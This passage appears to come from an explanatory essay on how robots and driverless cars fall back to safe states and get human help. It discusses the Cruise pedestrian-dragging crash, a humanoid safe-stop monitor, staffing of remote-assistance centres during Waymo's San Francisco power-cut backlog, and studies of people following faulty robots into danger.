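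$H$ is the hardest number to supply, because a robot whose software never connects the bottle with the toddler will put the harm at zero. The household-hazard tests by Chang and colleagues are encouraging, since most of the models recognized the dangers when asked about them. Developers could have the software ask the model about dangers before every action, but the model would also have to answer "no" reliably in harmless scenes. If it caught 87% of dangers but also gave warnings in 10% of harmless scenes, and one action in 10,000 was dangerous, only about 1 in 1,150 of its warnings would be right.

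## What happens after the warning: stopping, safe states and human help

A correct warning prevents harm only if the machine then does something safer. A machine's *fallback* is what it does when it can't safely carry on. The simplest fallback is to stop, but stopping can be dangerous too, and many machines need a person to get them moving again.

### Where a car should stop

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the end point of a fallback a *minimal risk condition*, meaning the car has come to a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. On a freeway, the car usually stops on the shoulder. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that if nobody answered a truck's request for help, the truck would carry out a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

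In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith objects that the concept sets no minimum standard for how safe the stop must be. A level 4 system has to handle its own fallback, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a busy lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver wouldn't pause, is arguably only level 3.

### The car that pulled over

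On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a minor side impact, pulling over is sensible, because a car stopped in the road blocks traffic and another driver may run into it. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month so that they would remain stopped after this kind of crash.

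The fallback depended on the same perception that had just failed. The car no longer detected the woman, so its software treated the road to the kerb as clear. A fallback that involves moving needs reliable information about the surroundings, and a machine in an uncommon situation may not have it.

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, pulling over is the better choice only when the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 1,000. After hitting a pedestrian, a car can't assume the chance is that low. Stopping in the lane is much more dangerous on a fast freeway, so the limit would be higher there, and no single fallback is right for every crash.

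### A robot that falls when it loses power

A factory arm bolted to the floor stops when someone presses a red button that cuts its power. But a humanoid robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it collapse, perhaps onto someone.

A humanoid therefore needs a controlled stop, in which software brings it to a stable standing pose. This can also fail if the floor is slippery, people are close by or the robot is holding something, as Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains.

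Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, describe PRISM, a system from Carnegie Mellon and Siemens that estimates whether a stop would succeed if it began now. For a robot in state $x$, which covers its position, pose and motion, they define

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = P(\text{reaches the standing pose in time, with no fall or collision} \mid \text{stop begins at } x)$$

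They trained a network to estimate this probability as follows:

1. Record the robot doing its normal job.
2. Recreate moments from the recording in a simulator, trigger the stop at each one, and note whether it succeeds.
3. Train the network to predict the result from the robot's state.
4. Find the kinds of moment where the network's predictions are worst, sample more moments of those kinds from new recordings, and train again.

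The fourth step saves simulation time because most moments are easy to classify and add little. The test robot, a Unitree G1, took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. The table compares PRISM with training on evenly spaced moments.

| Training data | Moments used | Safe moments recognized | Unsafe moments recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot, PRISM | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
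| Simulated robot, evenly spaced | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulated robot, evenly spaced, more data | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot, PRISM | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot, evenly spaced | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Real robot, evenly spaced, more data | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

PRISM did about as well at recognizing unsafe moments as a network trained on two-thirds more data. On the real robot's movements, it flagged 30% of the safe moments as unsafe. That test used only five runs, and the stops seem to have happened in simulation.

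About 28% of the stops failed when Sun and colleagues sampled moments evenly, although they call failed stops rare. Most of the failures in this job were collisions rather than falls. The robot's feet stayed still, but its arms or upper body hit something on the way to the standing pose because the stopping software took no account of nearby objects. A better stop might have prevented many of those collisions, and Sun and colleagues suggest using PRISM's results to design one.

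Developers can make PRISM more cautious. At the strictest setting Sun and colleagues report, it recognized 99.4% of unsafe moments in simulation but rejected 38% of safe ones. They argue that recognizing more than 99% satisfies SIL 2, an industrial safety level. This claim is too generous, because a safety level applies to the whole protective system, including its sensors and the stop itself, and the 99.4% comes from a simulator.

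PRISM also has trouble with uncommon situations. On simulated floors with more grip than those in its training, the share of unsafe moments it recognized fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. A robot that stops abruptly on such a floor can tip over the edges of its feet, a kind of failure the network hadn't learned. A household robot that walks from tiles onto a rubber mat could have the same problem.

A stable pose may not be enough in a home either. A robot that is helping someone out of the bath can't safely let go and stand upright. Its safe state might be to keep holding the person steady, or to lower them slowly onto a seat.

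### Five steps to useful help

A stop gains time, but it doesn't resolve the situation. A robot holding a pill bottle eventually has to put it somewhere. Koopman sets out five steps that have to work if a person is to help from a distance:

1. The machine detects that it is in an edge case and reduces the risk.
2. It calls for help over a reliable connection.
3. A person with the right skills is available, and urgent calls go first.
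4. That person grasps the situation.
5. That person has the authority to act, or can pass the problem to someone who does.

If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five work only $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time. In practice, failures tend to happen together. A confusing scene makes the first and fourth steps harder, and a disaster can cut the connection while filling the queue.

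The machine has to take the first step before the others because the danger may continue while it waits. A helper's advice would have come too late for the Waymo car that drove into the April flood. The remote assistant misjudged the Austin school bus at the fourth step, after the car had completed the first two.

### How many helpers does a fleet need?

Suppose $N$ machines each ask for help once every $T$ minutes, and each request takes $s$ minutes of a person's time. The average number of people busy is

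$$A = \frac{N s}{T}$$

If 1,000 machines each request help once an hour and each request takes two minutes to handle, $A$ is $1{,}000 \times 2/60$, or about 33. If something makes them all request help every five minutes, $A$ rises to 400.

A company needs more assistants than the average workload requires because requests don't arrive evenly. For an ordinary day with randomly timed requests, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 2.6 minutes with 34 assistants and about three seconds with 40.

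They make very little difference in a surge. Forty assistants who take two minutes per request can answer 20 a minute, so they need 50 minutes to get round 1,000 machines. If each machine needs help again three minutes after its last answer, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{N s}{c} - T = \frac{1{,}000 \times 2}{40} - 5 = 45 \text{ minutes}$$

where $c$ is the number of assistants. At any moment, only about 60 of the 1,000 machines would be working normally. The rest would be waiting for an answer or getting one.

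A company could hire 400 people to cover such surges, but nearly all of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. It could also reduce the number of requests, make each one quicker to handle, or take machines out of service early. All of these options need planning, because a surge may build faster than the company can call in extra staff.

### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

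Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars mostly had the right response to a dark traffic light, but many stopped because they asked for help as an extra precaution.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of those cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. In the remaining cases, about 64, someone may have had to retrieve the car.

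The cars crossed more than three-quarters of the dark traffic lights without a long stop, even assuming that each long stop happened at a different light. That is a fairly good record for a single car, but for a fleet in a city without working traffic lights, it meant hundreds of obstructions.

The city's emergency services had to deal with some of them:

- The first fire crew sent to the electrical substation where the power cut began found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it so that other crews could get in.
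- A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One waited on the line for most of 53 minutes.

SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the Saturday before. It says staff were too busy to record everything, and that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. Ending passenger service doesn't clear the streets if the cars still need help to leave. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

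Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the backlog, but the software was designed to ask for help at so many dark traffic lights. The third of his five steps failed because Waymo hadn't matched how often its cars asked for help to the number of people who could answer.

Smith suspects that the way companies manage their queues of help requests can make such delays worse. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so the order of responses mattered. Helping the tenth car in a line does nothing until the first one moves, and a system that handles each car separately cannot identify the car blocking the rest.

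Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for human help in the next power cut. It also removes a human check, which is reasonable where the cars usually make the right decision without one. The change won't help much after an earthquake, when the lights may be out and the road ahead may also be broken.

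In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman tells Yoshida that if 98% of 1,000 robotaxis cope with a disaster, 20 still get stuck. He proposes a full rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercise that US airports must hold every three years. A rehearsal could reveal that nobody answers a hotline, a problem that a traffic simulation would probably leave out.

### What the helper sees

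In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. His staff, rather than a Senate committee, wrote the resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Its most important finding is that all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help.

Without that number, outsiders can't check whether a company has enough staff. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time that February, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. They could answer at most 0.7 requests per car per hour if each took two minutes, or 8.4 if each took ten seconds. Waymo says in a letter published with Aurora's that answers usually take seconds and that its cars resolve most requests before anyone replies. If so, 70 people may well be enough on a normal day.

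Markey's office gives a lot of attention to transmission delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 milliseconds to its centers in the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work. A car moving at 25 miles an hour travels about 1.7 meters in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 meters in 250. That difference could be serious if the assistant were steering, but Waymo's assistants only give advice. The time a person takes to understand the scene matters much more, because the same car would travel 112 meters in ten seconds.

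The report also criticizes Waymo for letting its overseas assistants work without US driver's licenses. Knowing American road rules matters when the question is about a school bus. But the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, so keeping the work in the United States would not have prevented that error.

A remote assistant usually joins after a situation has begun. Koopman points out that the live view may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground was hit or only tripped, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. Finding out may take tens of seconds or longer. The assistant may also need a replay of what happened before the call. In the Cruise crash, the most important fact was that the pedestrian was under the car.

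Human helpers also have limited attention. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, with breaks and training in managing fatigue. Tesla's assistants spend about 7.5 hours of a shift at their desks, and the company's software checks them for signs of distraction. These measures help with tiredness, but a helper can also become careless when the same question nearly always has the same answer.

The companies mainly reply that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. This works when the vehicle can detect the danger itself. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delays following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. This check works much less well when the advice is about the very thing the car couldn't work out. As Koopman argues, a car that can't tell whether a light is red has no good way to catch an assistant who gets the color wrong.

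Assistants also differ in what they are allowed to do. Waymo's assistants can't drive a car remotely, though some have a tool that could move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Tesla's assistants can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. More control would clear a blocked street sooner, but it would also make a mistaken or malicious command more dangerous.

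Koopman also worries about responsibility. When something goes wrong, a company can say that its assistants only gave advice and the software made the decision, but software can't be held to account. He argues that assistants and their employers should be accountable to the extent that they avoidably contributed to the harm. Otherwise a company has less reason to pay for enough skilled people.

### Following a robot towards a fire

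People near a robot can also help it, without having to interpret a video feed. But they may defer to the robot when they should overrule it. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment, led by the University of California, Merced, in which nearly three in five participants followed a robot into mortal danger after it had lost its way and admitted its mistakes.

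*화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026) describes a study of about 300 students. The researchers built a virtual copy of their own laboratory, down to a red stapler on a desk. A robot guided each student through the virtual building, took two wrong turns and admitted both. Then a simulated fire or shooting began. In the fire, the students smelled smoke and felt hot air from a heater. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass.

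The robot told people that there was an emergency and that they should follow it. It then led them towards the danger, and 59% followed it past a safe exit or hiding place. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one that looked less human. If the two groups were about equal in size, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

When the robot's power went off and its guidance stopped, every student escaped or hid. So the students took the danger seriously and could find safety without the robot. The robot's instructions led many of them to ignore what they could see for themselves.

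In earlier experiments, too, most people deferred to unreliable robots. In a mock fire at Georgia Tech, 37 of 42 people followed a faulty robot's directions instead of leaving by the marked exit, R&D World reported. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds, although its advice was random and they had been told it could be wrong.

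But people don't always trust a robot that makes mistakes. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) found in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors made people more suspicious of a humanoid, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. The two findings may fit together, because someone who has to choose quickly in a fire has less time to doubt a robot than someone chatting with one. The Merced researchers also think that stress narrows people's attention and makes them more inclined to rely on others.

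Students wearing headsets know the fire can't hurt them, so the 59% may not apply in a real fire. A comparison with a human guide who made the same two wrong turns would show how much of the effect is specific to robots. Even if the true figure is half as large, a robot's apology is clearly not enough to make everyone check its next instruction.

A robot that may be wrong about the way out can do harm even while standing still, if it keeps giving directions. Its safe state should therefore include withdrawing the advice, for example by announcing "I don't know the way out. Follow the exit signs." Similarly, a household robot that asks for help should avoid suggesting the answer. "Is it all right to leave these tablets on the table?" may lead a tired parent to simply agree, whereas "Where should these tablets go?" prompts the parent to think about the toddler.

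### A stranger's view of the kitchen

Makers of home robots also use remote operators. When 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it offered to have a company operator guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do alone. The operator sees the home through the robot's cameras. 1X said owners would have to approve the sessions, and could put parts of the home off limits and have the software blur people in the video.

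An operator who controls a robot's arms has a bigger role than Waymo's assistants, who answer a question and leave the driving to the car. The operator needs a fast connection throughout the chore. Transmission delay matters more than it does for Waymo, particularly if the robot is carrying something hot or touching a person.

Remote operation can help robots learn rare cases. The operator takes over when the robot can't handle a situation, so each session produces a demonstration of something missing from the robot's training, much as DAgger does. The company can use that recording to train every other robot it has sold, but it also then has video of private places in somebody's home, such as a bedroom or medicine cabinet.

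The privacy measures can also remove information the operator needs. If the software blurs people, the operator may not be able to tell whether the small figure by the sofa is a toddler or a dog. If the robot sends only a close-up of the pill bottle, the operator can read the label but won't see the child. A better compromise might be for the robot to send a short description first, such as "open pill bottle, child two metres away", and show video only if the operator needs it, though this depends on the robot having noticed the child.

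Staffing would be hard too. If 1,000 home robots each sent a hundred flags a day, and a person spent two minutes on each, the flags would keep about 139 people busy on average, day and night. Each flag would also let a stranger see into the home, usually for a false alarm. Robots should therefore save remote help for cases where the possible harm is serious.

Some of those cases are too urgent to wait for permission, and a resident who has fallen and doesn't answer can't approve a video session. The household would have to decide in advance whether an operator may look in after a suspected fall, who else the robot should call, and what it should do if the internet connection is down.
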